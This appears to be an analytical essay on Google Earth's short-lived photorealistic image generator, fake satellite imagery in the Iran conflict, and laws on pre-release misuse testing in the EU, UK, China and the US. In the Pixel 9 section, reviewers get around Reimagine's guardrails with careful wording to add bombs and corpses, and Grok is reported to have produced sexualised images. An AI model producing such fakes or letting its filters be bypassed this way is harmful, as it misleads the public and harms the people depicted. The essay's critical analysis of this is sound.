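Google's feature saves people who fake satellite images a little time and skill. Deepfake Watch stresses that the fake picture of the American base in Bahrain took several manual steps, which Google reduced to one prompt. But DW's *Fake satellite images distort Iran conflict* (2026) reported in March, four months before the launch, that AI tools had already made it trivial to add destruction to a picture from Google Earth or Bing Maps.

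The difference in realism was probably even smaller. Nano Banana 2 had been available in other Google products since February, so a forger could have used the same model on the same terrain. Starting from a real view, including a screenshot, avoids some common mistakes. Brady Africk, who analyses satellite imagery at the American Enterprise Institute, told AFP that many AI fakes have odd angles, blurred details and invented features.

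The effect on credibility is harder to judge. Someone who sees a picture on X can't tell which tool made it. A forger could display the fake in Google Earth's window or write "Google Earth" in the caption, but both were possible before with a little editing. Van Ess's claim that fakes inherit credibility from Google Earth is plausible, but neither he nor Google has tested how much the name adds.

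anlen and Gregory concede that people could already make such images with other tools. They answer that there is an "enormous difference" between something being possible and a trusted platform offering it ready-made, and that Google was also making manipulation seem normal. The point about ease has some force, but mainly for pranksters and people with local grudges, who would account for most of the added risk.

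### What planners and teachers would lose

Image generation in Google Earth has practical uses besides disinformation, although GeoConfirmed suggested it might have none. Horowitz advertised the feature to teachers, architects and urban planners, and Geoawesome's *Google shuts down Nano Banana image generation in Google Earth* makes a better case for its use in their work than Google did. Planners need pictures of things that don't exist yet. A resident who can't read a technical drawing may immediately understand a proposed street shown in a picture of the real neighbourhood, and students can learn from a reconstruction of an ancient city.

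Existing tools limit how much the feature adds in benefits as well as risks. A teacher can paste a screenshot of Pompeii into another image generator as easily as a forger can paste one of Gaza, so if the button saves the forger only three minutes, it saves the teacher no more than that. Google's defenders can't consistently argue that the feature is harmless because the alternatives are so easy and also that planners badly need it.

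Teachers and planners far outnumber forgers, so the total convenience could still be large. But an image generator also poses a risk to a reference they all use. Whether that risk is serious depends partly on what similar fakes have done in the past.

### The fake damage to a base in Bahrain

On 28 February 2026, as missiles and drones struck Bahrain early in the war with Iran, a pair of satellite images labelled "before" and "after" began to circulate. The second showed severe damage to an American naval base. *Inconsistencies In Before/After Image Showing Damage To US Base In Bahrain* (Schenk, 2026) discusses a copy posted on Facebook that day without a description.

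Reports disagree about how other people captioned the image. DW and the Taipei Times (2026), which carried AFP's report, say the Tehran Times, a state-aligned Iranian newspaper, presented it as a destroyed American radar in Qatar. AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media* says other users identified the location as Al Udeid, an air base in Qatar. But Jewish News' *AI fakes and recycled war footage flood social media amid Iran conflict*, summarising work by BBC Verify, says the Tehran Times claimed to show the US Fifth Fleet's headquarters in Bahrain. The genuine picture shows that headquarters, so Jewish News may have confused the real location with the caption.

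The audience figures also differ. anlen and Gregory report hundreds of thousands of views before investigators exposed the fake. DW reports more than 950,000 for the Tehran Times post alone, and the Taipei Times reports millions as the picture spread in several languages. These figures are compatible if they cover different dates and different numbers of copies. None shows how many viewers believed the picture.

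Schenk, who works for the fact-checking site Lead Stories, exposed it by laying one image over the other. Two extra structures had appeared on a nearly flat roof, and some solar panels had changed shape. Explosions don't cause changes like these. The same vehicles also stood in exactly the same places, so the pictures couldn't have been taken years apart. DW matched the "before" picture to a Google Earth capture dated 10 February 2025.

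This case supports the critics less than they suggest. The forger took a picture from Google Earth, and investigators used Google Earth's archive to find the original. A picture made with "create image" would have had the same weakness, because it would also have started from a real view that others could look up. Images from Planet Labs and Airbus confirmed a real strike on the base, so the fake misled people about the damage but not about whether an attack had happened. None of the reports identifies a decision anyone made because of the fake.

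Investigators won't always have a recent satellite picture to compare with a suspected fake. When images appeared to show a fire at the main terminal of Niamey airport in Niger, the satellite company Vantor used its own imagery to help show that they were fake. But during the war with Iran, satellite companies limited public access to their sharpest pictures, and DW says that fakes took their place. A feature that adds little risk in peacetime could therefore add more when investigators lose one of their main ways of exposing fakes.

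### The Pentagon and Lancaster fakes

The other two well-known cases involved pictures that seemed to have been taken at the scene. On 22 May 2023, the fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on Twitter, helped by an account that looked like a feed from Bloomberg, the financial news company. The S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell about 0.3 per cent shortly after 10 a.m., according to the Los Angeles Times' *How a fake AI photo of a Pentagon blast went viral* (2023), and rebounded once people learned that the picture was a hoax. Fortune (2023) also describes the reaction as brief. A trader who knew the fall was coming could have made money from it, even though it was small.

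In December 2025, after a small earthquake shook north-west England overnight, a picture that seemed to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster appeared on social media. Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while it inspected the structure. The quake had done no damage, but 32 passenger and freight services were delayed (1News, *Trains cancelled over AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge*, 2025).

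Lord Hendy, a British transport minister, later said that Network Rail had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report (Parallel Parliament, *Railways*, 2025). Whether or not it believed the picture, Network Rail stopped the trains because it couldn't safely ignore it. The number of such fakes therefore matters much more than their realism, since ten poor pictures of ten bridges could lead to ten inspections. This is the best evidence that making image generators slightly more convenient could matter, because a button that attracts thousands of casual users could cause many wasted inspections.

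The three cases offer less support for inherited credibility. These pictures were believable because of a state-aligned newspaper, an account resembling a financial news service and an earthquake a few hours earlier. Only the Bahrain fake used a real satellite view, and it spread even though the Tehran Times put it in the wrong country.

### Can people recognise a fake satellite picture?

Most people probably can't tell when a satellite image has been altered. Symeon Papadopoulos, who studies media verification at the Greek research institute CERTH, told DW that the majority have "very limited familiarity" with such images, so a small change will usually go unnoticed. Few people know how smoke from a burning refinery looks from orbit, so they have less to compare the image with than they would for a picture of a hand.

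*How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online quiz in which more than 12,500 people made about 287,000 judgements of whether ordinary pictures were real or generated. Participants were right 62 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. They did best on portraits of people and had much more trouble with natural and urban landscapes.

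A satellite view is an unusual kind of landscape, so people could well do worse on satellite pictures. People taking the quiz also knew that some of the pictures were fake, which probably made them more suspicious. Outside the quiz, however, viewers can read replies and see who posted a picture.

These findings show that fake satellite pictures are dangerous. They don't show that the "create image" button made them more dangerous, because someone who can't recognise a fake made with the button can't recognise one made from a screenshot either.

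### Evidence on the liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage someone gains by dismissing real evidence as fake when people know fakes are easy to make. Jake Godin of Bellingcat told NPR that the feature would make governments more likely to deny genuine satellite images. According to anlen and Gregory, people had already dismissed genuine evidence as AI-generated during the war with Iran, months before the launch. The dividend therefore existed before the feature did, and it is unclear how much Google Earth would have added to it.

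*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about real political scandals and then read invented responses from the politicians, some of which falsely called the story misinformation. These denials increased support for the politician and worked better than saying nothing or apologising.

The denials worked against written reports of a scandal but were largely ineffective against video. They also did not reduce people's general trust in the media. This partly supports the critics, since it confirms that dismissing a real scandal as fake can work, but it also suggests that strong visual evidence offers some protection.

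It isn't clear whether a satellite image holds up against denials more like text or like video. It is visual, but most people need an expert to tell them that a grey patch used to be a school, so they end up trusting the expert's words. I expect denials to work better against it than against a video of a politician speaking. The experiments took place before convincing generated video became common, so denials of video may now work better than they did then.

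Schiff, Schiff and Bueno measured what happens when a politician denies a story. Their results can't show whether denials become more effective once people know that a particular tool exists, as Van Ess claims. The claims of damage from the launch have a similar problem. Axios reported that OSINTtechnical, a large X account covering open-source investigations, wrote of "immediate, catastrophic damage" to the credibility of satellite imagery, but the account gave no measurement. Two other opponents of the feature, anlen and Gregory, expect Google Earth to remain an invaluable public resource.

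### Other ways to build it

Google could put the generator in a separate product with its own name, and users could bring views from the map into it. It has already done something similar for businesses. According to the notes for an episode of a mapping podcast by Forrest, Google has been rolling out tools that generate pictures and video based on real Street View imagery, with uses in advertising and film.

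Moving the image generator out of Google Earth into a separate product would reduce the association between the map and invented pictures, which is the critics' main complaint. People could still use it to make fakes, but if the marginal-risk argument is right, that hardly matters, because forgers can make them without it. Planners and teachers would need a few more clicks. Some association would remain if the product carried Google's name and used its imagery, so the company would have to avoid advertising the pictures as coming from Google Earth.

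Google could also keep the button in the map but have it produce drawings. An architect can show an empty lot as a shopping district in watercolour or as a plain white model, and clients are used to both. A drawing of a burning refinery wouldn't pass as a satellite photograph. A forger could ask another generator to make the drawing realistic, but that would be more work than starting from a screenshot. Google would lose its photorealistic cabin and "hyper-realistic" Pompeii, but most planning uses would still work.

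Users would ask for a drawing "in the style of a satellite photo", so the software should convert every picture to a drawing, whatever the request. A team could test the conversion by showing people the results and asking whether each one is a photograph or an illustration, which is much easier than testing whether a picture of a warehouse in Georgia is harmful.

Blocking sensitive regions looks less promising. A list of military sites would have covered the naval base and the Pentagon but not the bridge in Lancaster. Lists also cause political trouble, because someone has to decide which borders and conflicts to include. They can also reveal the sites they are supposed to protect. The Federation of American Scientists found that Yandex's blurring revealed the exact locations of the sites it hid, and a refusal to draw on a particular hillside could do the same.

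Geoawesome prefers to keep photographic pictures but separate them clearly from the rest of the map. The interface would distinguish what a sensor observed from what a model calculated, predicted, simulated or illustrated. Generated scenes would have a prominent frame and a record of the prompt, the original view and the time. These measures would help honest users, who could otherwise mistake a proposed building for an existing one, but would do less to stop a forger, who can crop out the frame.

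Other trusted services need different solutions. Search engines have always shown false pages alongside true ones, so their users have some practice in judging what they find. Adding a clearly separate image tool might not change much. A news app is more like the map, because readers expect the outlet to have checked every picture. A generator that let readers make pictures under the outlet's name would be hard to justify, even if it only made cartoons.

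Of these designs, drawings seem best for a map, with a separate product for people who need photographic results. Drawings give up little that planners need, and Google can choose them without knowing how much trust a photographic generator would destroy. Burley and Parsons may exaggerate how fast people would lose that trust, but if it took decades to rebuild, Google would be taking a large risk just to save its users a few clicks.

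### Data that would settle the dispute

Google already has some of the missing evidence. Its records should show how many people used "create image" to fake attacks and disasters on the day the feature was online, and how many were already uploading satellite views to Gemini to do the same. If thousands a day were doing so before the launch, the button probably added little. If almost nobody was, the button did attract newcomers like those in the earlier example. Journalists testing the feature would inflate that day's figure, so Google would have to exclude them or run a longer private trial.

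An experiment could test van Ess's claim that fakes inherit credibility from the map. Researchers would show the same generated picture to three groups, one seeing it alone, one with the caption "satellite image", and one inside Google Earth's window. If the third group believes it no more often than the others, van Ess is wrong. The researchers should repeat the experiment with investigators and news editors, whose mistakes do more damage.

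To test for the liar's dividend, researchers would show everyone a genuine satellite picture of a destroyed school. They would first tell half the people that Google Earth can generate such scenes, and the other half only that AI image generators exist. Some people in each half would also read an official's claim that the picture is fake. The researchers would then measure how much more this denial reduces belief among people who know about the Google Earth feature. If about half of people believe the picture to begin with, the study would need roughly 3,100 people in each of the four groups, or about 12,500 in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points in the denial's effect. A study of that size is feasible, since Schiff, Schiff and Bueno surveyed more people.

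A company could run both experiments with mock-ups before launch, so a test might be able to clear a generator for use in a map. Tests of prompts and filters couldn't do this, but a test of what users believe could at least show that the immediate effects are small. It could not rule out a slow loss of trust over several years. To detect that, researchers would have to record how often officials dismiss genuine satellite images as AI, and how often courts and editors ask for more than a Google Earth screenshot. They would also need to track trust in a rival map without a generator, because trust in all pictures may be falling anyway.

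## Making pre-release testing a legal duty

Google could have run experiments like these before launching "create image", but it had little commercial reason to. Testing costs money and delays a launch, and most of the people a fake would hurt, such as residents of a town shown in ruins, are not the customers Google wanted to please. Supporters of legislation conclude that companies racing to launch won't test enough unless the law requires it and outsiders can check the results.

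Competition makes the problem worse. Suppose two companies are about to add image generators to their maps, and a proper misuse test would take each eight weeks, as in Ofcom's example. If only one company tests, its rival has the market to itself for those eight weeks. The company that tests gets no credit for the abuses it prevents, because nobody sees them. Each might be willing to test if the other had to, and a law can require both to do it.

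The record partly supports this argument. OpenAI tests voluntarily and publishes figures, but Ofcom heard that some firms are too eager to launch to fix the problems their testers find. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) argues that similar pressure lay behind Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, and that its makers removed safeguards or never built them "in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". Emily Black, a computer scientist at New York University, told Hong after the Google Earth episode that policymakers should work with experts on better solutions.

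### What EU law requires before a launch

Article 34 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2022), usually called the Digital Services Act, is the closest thing to a pre-release testing law for large online services. It applies to platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission, the EU's executive, has designated them by name. Each year, these services must assess the "systemic risks" they create. They must also do so "prior to deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

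The risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public security and public health. DSA Observatory's *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports* warns that these categories leave much room for interpretation. According to PPC Land, a marketing news site, companies must also examine intentional manipulation of their services and differences between regions and languages. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find.

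A fake picture of an attack could affect public security, so the Act can cover the kind of abuse van Ess demonstrated. But the company first decides whether a new function will have a "critical impact". The required assessment also doesn't have to include testing. A company could write down what might go wrong and submit the document without trying any adversarial prompts.

### Does the Act cover Google Earth?

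The legal duties on designated services probably don't apply to Google Earth. The European Commission's list of those services, updated on 6 November 2026, includes Google Search, Google Play, Google Maps, Google Shopping and YouTube, but not Google Earth.

The Act treats a service as a platform if it stores content from users and shows it to the public. Google Maps qualifies because of its reviews and photographs. Google's *Information about Monthly Active Recipients under the Digital Services Act (EU)* (2025) counts only the parts of Maps that display users' content. It also lists other Google services that might count as platforms, including Pub.dev, a code-sharing site with fewer than 100,000 users in the EU. It does not list Google Earth, which mostly shows Google's own imagery.

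Companies first decide for themselves whether their services count as platforms. Article 24, in the text published by the Council of the European Union (2022), requires every platform to publish its user numbers at least every six months, and regulators use these numbers to decide which services to designate. A company that doesn't regard a service as a platform doesn't publish a number for it. Google has disputed the status of Waze, its navigation app, even though drivers share reports on it. Tar (2026), in *Waze might be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, reported in March that Waze had passed the user threshold and that Google opposed designation. Waze was still not on the list of designated services in November.

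Article 34 also covers a designated service's "related systems", so a regulator might try to apply it to Google Earth as a system related to Google Maps. Vergnolle makes the same argument about Grok and X. The argument is stronger there because Grok answered people inside X and published its pictures on X, whereas "Create image" ran in a separate product and its pictures never appeared in Google Maps. No regulator has publicly ruled on the point.

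If Google had put the button in Maps instead, it would have had to consider Article 34. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2025* (2025) suggests what such an assessment might have concluded. Google wrote 42 statements of possible harm and applied 39 of them to Maps, rating the severity and probability of each before and after its safeguards. It found a low risk that misleading information about elections, civic discourse or civil unrest would be available on Maps, partly because content there is unlikely to go viral.

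That point makes sense for fake restaurant reviews, but an assessment confined to what spreads inside the service would have missed the danger of van Ess's picture, which got millions of views on X without ever appearing on the public map. The law is broader, because Article 34 also covers risks from how people use a service.

The Act may soon matter more for image generators. On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, as a very large search engine. The duties start four months after a company learns of its designation, so OpenAI's first assessment is due around the end of December. The Commission has not yet published the decision, so outsiders can't tell whether it covers ChatGPT's image generator.

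### TikTok Lite

The Commission first used the pre-launch duty against TikTok. In spring 2024 the company added a rewards programme to TikTok Lite, a smaller version of its app. Users earned points for tasks such as watching videos and could exchange the points for Amazon vouchers or gift cards. The Commission feared that the programme would encourage addictive behaviour, especially in children.

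On 17 April the European Commission gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment, according to European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*. TikTok did not comply. On 22 April the Commission opened a formal case and announced that it intended to impose interim measures, and within two days TikTok had suspended the TikTok Lite rewards programme. The company had not assessed the risks before launch, according to the Observatory's later note, *TikTok to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite rewards programme from the EU*.

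The case ended on 5 August with a binding promise from TikTok to remove the programme for good (European Commission, *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU*, 2024). TikTok also promised not to launch a substitute that got around the ban. It paid no fine, but breaking the promise would count as breaking the Act (EU Reporter, 2024). The case took 105 days and was the first that the Commission closed under the Act.

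The duty worked well here because the Commission only had to ask TikTok for a document, which the company failed to produce. It didn't have to prove that vouchers make teenagers addicted to videos. If the Act had covered Google Earth, the Commission could have sent Google the same request on 31 July.

However, the Commission questioned TikTok only after the launch. The Act doesn't make companies wait for approval, so they still decide whether to release a feature.

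### Grok

The case against X has gone much more slowly. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok edit photographs of real people to remove their clothes. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* reports that Grok produced at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days, citing figures from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Vergnolle writes that Grok also produced at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

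The Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January 2026. It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks, and whether X sent it a separate report on Grok's functions before deploying them (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). PPC Land reports that failing to send this report could breach Article 42 of the Digital Services Act as well as Article 34.

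By 3 December, 311 days later, the Commission had not announced a decision. Its enforcement list has no entry on Grok after January, and Vergnolle still wrote of the outcome as yet to come. The Commission accepted a plan from X in July, but that plan concerns transparency and researchers' access to data (European Commission, *Commission accepts X's action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026).

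TikTok could end its case by withdrawing one programme, whereas the Grok case raises the question of what an assessment has to include. Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had published mentioned Grok as a risk. One discussed child sexual abuse material but rated its spread a "low risk item". Vergnolle argues that X had to include Grok because it is either part of X or a related system. If the Commission agrees, companies will find it harder to leave a generator out of their assessments by calling it a separate product. The decision could affect a future version of "create image".

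In other recent cases, the Commission has begun to criticise what the assessments contain. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) describes a preliminary finding in November that TikTok had not adequately assessed how its video feed could draw people into long runs of harmful videos. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, is closer to misuse testing. The Commission objects that Meta failed to study scammers' recurring tactics, including adverts with AI-generated pictures of public figures, and wants Meta to base its assessments on the best available evidence about what scammers do.

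That nearly requires thinking like an adversary. Meta can still reply, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover. But the finding also shows that a weak assessment can go uncorrected for years. The Commission believes the risk stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual reports.

### The AI Act's marking duties

The EU's AI Act deals with generated pictures more directly, but it mainly requires companies to mark them. Under Article 50, the provider of an image generator must give its output a machine-readable mark that identifies it as artificial. The mark must be as effective and robust as is technically feasible. People who use AI professionally to make deepfakes must also disclose that the content is artificial. The Act's definition of a deepfake includes places and events as well as people, so a satellite picture with an invented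 bomb crater could count.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, two days after Google removed "create image". The Act therefore did not yet require Google to make the pictures detectable while the feature was available, although Hong writes that it did. Amendments made in 2026 gave generators already on the market more time to add the marks, apparently until 2 December.

The timing makes little difference to the Google Earth case, because Google already used SynthID. A generator could comply with Article 50 and still draw a nuclear plant in Iran for anyone who asked. Article 55 requires adversarial testing, but only of the most powerful general-purpose models, and a company could meet that duty without testing the map it adds the model to.

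EU lawmakers have since gone further by banning AI tools that undress people. The ban took effect in the first week of December. Vergnolle doubts that new rules are the best response when the Commission has yet to enforce the existing ones against X. A ban is easier to write for these tools than for a map generator because they have few legitimate uses, whereas planners have good reasons to add imaginary buildings to a landscape.

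### Britain's duty to reassess

The trigger in the UK's Online Safety Act 2023 is broader than the EU's. Before making any significant change to its design or operation, a service must reassess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on it. The duty applies to search engines and to services where users can see one another's content, whatever their size. Google Earth may be covered if people can open each other's projects, and adding an image generator is surely a significant change. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, can fine a company up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

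The Act covers illegal content and content that harms children, but most misinformation is legal. Before the bill became law, the government dropped a planned duty on legal content that harms adults.

Some fabricated crisis imagery would still be illegal. The Act made it an offence to send a message knowing it to be false and intending to cause its audience non-trivial psychological or physical harm. Someone who sent a fake image of a burning chemical plant to terrify the neighbours might be guilty of this. A fake commissioned by a foreign state could fall under a separate offence of foreign interference. But someone who posted a fake image of a migrant caravan to win an argument would probably not be breaking the law. A company could therefore carry out the British assessment conscientiously and hardly consider the pictures van Ess made.

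### China's pass marks

China comes closest to a compulsory misuse test with a fixed pass mark. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative service that could influence opinion have had to carry out a security assessment and register with the authorities. TC260-003, a technical document that China's cybersecurity standards committee issued in February 2024, sets out how to do the assessment. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, adopted the same basic approach in November 2025. The standard is formally voluntary, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because they must register.

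Under TC260-003, a company compiles three banks of questions, draws a random sample from each and counts the results:

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| General test of what the service generates | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of outputs acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the service should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

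The general bank must cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group is content that violates "core socialist values", which includes inciting people to overthrow the state, damaging the country's image, promoting terrorism, and spreading false and harmful information. The other four cover discrimination, commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in specialised fields such as medicine.

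Fixed numbers are hard for a manager to argue with, and the third bank keeps a company from passing by making its service refuse everything. Few voluntary tests in the West have a public rule of this kind.

But with only an overall pass mark, an image generator could pass despite failing every question on one risk. The bank needs only 50 questions on false and harmful information. If it has 2,000 questions in total, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about 25 of them. A generator that failed all of these but passed every other question would still score about 97.5 per cent and pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would prevent this, though the company would need more questions to make each result reliable.

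The companies also write their own questions and can do the assessment themselves, so a firm can raise its score by asking easier questions. A pass allows up to one failure in ten, which gives a persistent adversary plenty of opportunities.

The more serious problem is what the Chinese authorities count as unsafe. A chatbot that accurately described the killing of protesters around Tiananmen Square in 1989 would probably lose marks under the first group of risks. A genuine satellite picture of a detention camp in Xinjiang might count as damaging the country's image. A service can't avoid the problem by refusing every political question, because the bank of questions it should answer includes China's political system and history. The method that could detect fake bomb craters also works for political censorship, because it measures only how well a service follows the policy chosen for the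 test.

### American laws on frontier models

American states have concentrated on much larger disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the biggest AI developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage. These kinds of incident include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. A forged satellite picture doesn't fit any of the kinds the law covers, even if it stops trains or briefly moves the stock market.

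New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 also target the most advanced models and the worst harms. SB 315 will add annual independent audits from 2028. These are a significant step for outside checking, but the auditors will examine how developers handle catastrophic risks. None of the three laws would have required Google to test an image button on a map.

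The most relevant federal document is a voluntary profile of generative AI risks, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in July 2024. The twelve risks it lists include damage to "information integrity", which covers disinformation. NIST recommends red teaming and warns that tests before deployment may not reflect how people will use a system. A Google team that followed this advice would have had good reason to test edited satellite views, but it could ignore the advice without penalty.

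The advice also depends on who is in office. In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan recommended removing references to misinformation from the risk framework that the profile builds on.

### Independent testers and published results

A duty to test is worth little if the company does the testing in private and nobody can challenge it. The EU addresses this partly by requiring designated services to undergo an independent audit at least once a year and send the report to regulators (European Commission). Google has published a response to each year's audit recommendations (see, for example, Google, 2025).

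The auditors are not fully independent. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), which sets the rules for these audits, says the auditor is an organisation that the audited company "has contracted", according to the copy on Eurlexa. Because the audits are yearly, they may also examine a new feature months after its launch, when most of the harm has already happened.

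It would be better if the regulator chose the tester and the company paid a fixed fee. The tester would get the finished feature for two weeks before launch and publish a summary on launch day. For a map, the tester could be a university group working with investigators like van Ess. The company could still launch against the tester's advice, but the summary would make that public.

Publication has already proved useful. Vergnolle could not have established that X left Grok out of three annual reports if the reports had not been public. A company is also likely to take more care over a test if rivals and journalists will read the results.

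But a company can publish a long report without revealing much. Google's report gives a low rating for misleading civic information on Maps but includes no test results that would let a reader check it. A useful report on an image generator would state how many attempts the testers made, for which kinds of event and place, and how many succeeded. Google could keep the exact prompts secret, since publishing them would help forgers. The results of the 900 attempts in the test plan for a satellite map would fit in a half-page table.

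Annual reports also come too late to warn anyone. In December 2025, Google published its assessment for the year to June 2025. On the same schedule, a feature launched on 30 July 2026 would not appear in a report until December 2027. Article 42 already requires companies to send the Commission their assessments soon after finishing them, so regulators could ask for a short public version at the same time.

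### Would a legal duty do more harm than good?

Critics of legislation expect companies to respond by filling in forms, and the EU's experience offers good examples. Grok was missing from all three of X's annual reports, and Meta's assessments apparently changed little in four years. If a law accepts any document, companies can satisfy it with paperwork alone. That is harder when the law requires an outside tester to make a specified number of attempts at misuse, though companies may then be encouraged to stop at that number.

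Delay is a more serious problem for products that change often. OpenAI released its three image generators of 2026 within about 140 working days. If each had needed a new exercise as long as the one in Ofcom's example, testing would have taken 114 of those days. Much of that work could run alongside development, but a sensible law would still require the full exercise only when a generator enters a new kind of service or gains an important new ability. The "critical impact" condition in Article 34 could set this limit if the Commission explained what the condition means.

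Large companies can also afford testing much more easily. Ofcom's exercise takes 143 person-days, which would be a negligible amount of work for Google but would occupy everyone at a ten-person company for nearly three weeks. The EU avoids this problem by limiting Article 34 to services with more than 45 million users. But a service's size is a poor measure of how much people rely on it. A fake picture in a small app that publishes flood warnings for one region may do more damage than one on a shopping site with 100 million customers. Public funding for testers would let the law cover such small services without driving them out of business.

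The objection about speech is the hardest to answer. *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act* argues that nothing in the Act's wording makes disinformation an obvious systemic risk. Experts, politicians and campaigners built a consensus over years that it is one, although researchers still disagree about how common false information is and how much it changes people's views. A regulator who decides which false pictures are dangerous is therefore making a political choice. Political influence can lead to more control of speech, as in China, or less, as in the American plan to delete misinformation from a risk framework.

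Disputes over speech also make enforcement harder. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the Digital Services Act, partly because X's blue checkmarks could mislead users. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September 2026 to support X's request that the EU's General Court annul the decision. The Commission can expect similar resistance if it punishes an American company for a badly tested image generator, although X's case does not concern Grok or testing.

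Lawmakers can reduce the danger to free speech by requiring companies to test their tools and publish the results without telling them which pictures to block. Google would have to reveal that its tool would draw a bombed hospital in Gaza on request, and could then defend that choice in public. The government would still have some influence through the topics it told companies to test. It might require tests for fake pictures of riots at home but not for fake pictures of atrocities by a hostile state, so the independent testers should choose at least some of the topics.

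## Can a launch team foresee the misuse?

Testers can only choose topics they have thought of. OpenAI and Google have both argued that real users come up with abuses no tester would imagine, whereas many critics of "create image" thought its misuse was obvious. The headline of Schenck's report on the rollback called the reasons "depressingly predictable". Warnings published before 30 July 2026 are better evidence that the misuse was foreseeable, because the headline appeared after the event, when most things look predictable.

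### Early warnings about fake satellite images

Researchers had been working on the problem for years. The *Overview on the Generation and Detection of Synthetic and Manipulated Satellite Images* (2022) lists a 2018 method for detecting splicing, in which a forger pastes part of one picture into another. In 2021 Zhao and colleagues released the first collection of fake satellite images, according to *Geo-DefakeHop* (2021). Their software learned what one urban area looks like from above and then applied that look to the base map of a different place, as *Evaluation of Pre-Trained CNN Models for Geographic Fake Image Detection* (2022) explains.

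*Geo-DefakeHop* also warned that adversaries could use such pictures to hide military infrastructure or invent it. The Federation of American Scientists analyst did the latter in July 2026 by making a picture of a fake missile silo. Eight months before Google's launch, *Deepfake Geography* (2025) warned that image generators could "fabricate geographical events".

So specialists knew about the danger. But these researchers mostly wanted to build software that detects fakes, and they often imagined the forger as a hostile state. A product manager at Google Earth could have read all of this work and still considered fakes a military problem.

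### Bombs and car wrecks on the Pixel 9

A much closer precedent was Reimagine, a photo-editing tool on Google's own Pixel 9, a phone released in August 2024. Users selected part of a photo and typed a description, and the tool generated content in that spot. They could not select people. According to a review in the technology publication The Verge, quoted in beSpacific's *Google's AI 'Reimagine' editing tool can create disturbing photos*, the light, shadows and perspective usually matched the original. "Create image" later did much the same to satellite views.

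Google had suggested using the tool to add autumn leaves or greener grass, according to the Australian technology magazine Information Age. In a week of testing, The Verge's reviewers added car wrecks, smoking bombs in public places, drug paraphernalia, and sheets that seemed to cover bloody corpses. The tool had what they called "obvious guardrails", but they got around these with careful wording (quoted in Belshaw, *Reimagining misinformation*).

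Google replied that it designed its tools "to respect the intent of user prompts", so they might produce offensive content when a user asked for it. It added that it had clear policies and would keep refining its safeguards. Tom's Guide's *It's shockingly easy to make offensive AI images with the Pixel 9* prints the statement in full. Google also pointed out that edited photos carried metadata, a record stored in the image file, but The Media Leader, a trade publication, noted that a screenshot would not preserve it.

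Google did fix some failures that reviewers reported. The phone's separate image generator, Pixel Studio, drew cartoon characters using cocaine or dressed as German soldiers. It stopped doing so after the website Digital Trends spoke to Google, according to MacRumors' *Google's Pixel AI Image Creation and Editing Tools Are Kind of Terrifying* (2024).

An article in Tech Policy Press urged Google to consider pausing Reimagine until officials had certified the results of the 2024 US election. It also suggested disabling the tool near police stations, schools, places of worship and polling places. So nearly two years before "create image", Google had public advice to take location into account in an image editor and public notice that screenshots defeat file-based labels.

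### Invented riots in Veo 3

In May 2025 Google released Veo 3, which generates short videos with sound. TIME's *Google's Veo 3 Can Make Deepfakes of Riots, Election Fraud, Conflict* (2025) describes videos the magazine's journalists made with it, including a Pakistani crowd setting fire to a Hindu temple, an election worker shredding ballots, and Palestinians gratefully accepting American aid in Gaza. Days after a driver hit a crowd in Liverpool, and after police had said the driver was white, Veo 3 produced a similar scene with a Black driver.

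Veo 3 blocked many other requests, especially about migrants or violence, and generally would not show recognisable public figures. It also refused to make a fictional hurricane because the video "could be misinterpreted as real and cause unnecessary panic or confusion". The same explanation would have applied to the flooded Capitol that Google Earth generated 14 months later. The software generated that explanation, so it may not match any rule written by Google's staff. Still, the refusal shows that a Google generator could reject a fake disaster as dangerous.

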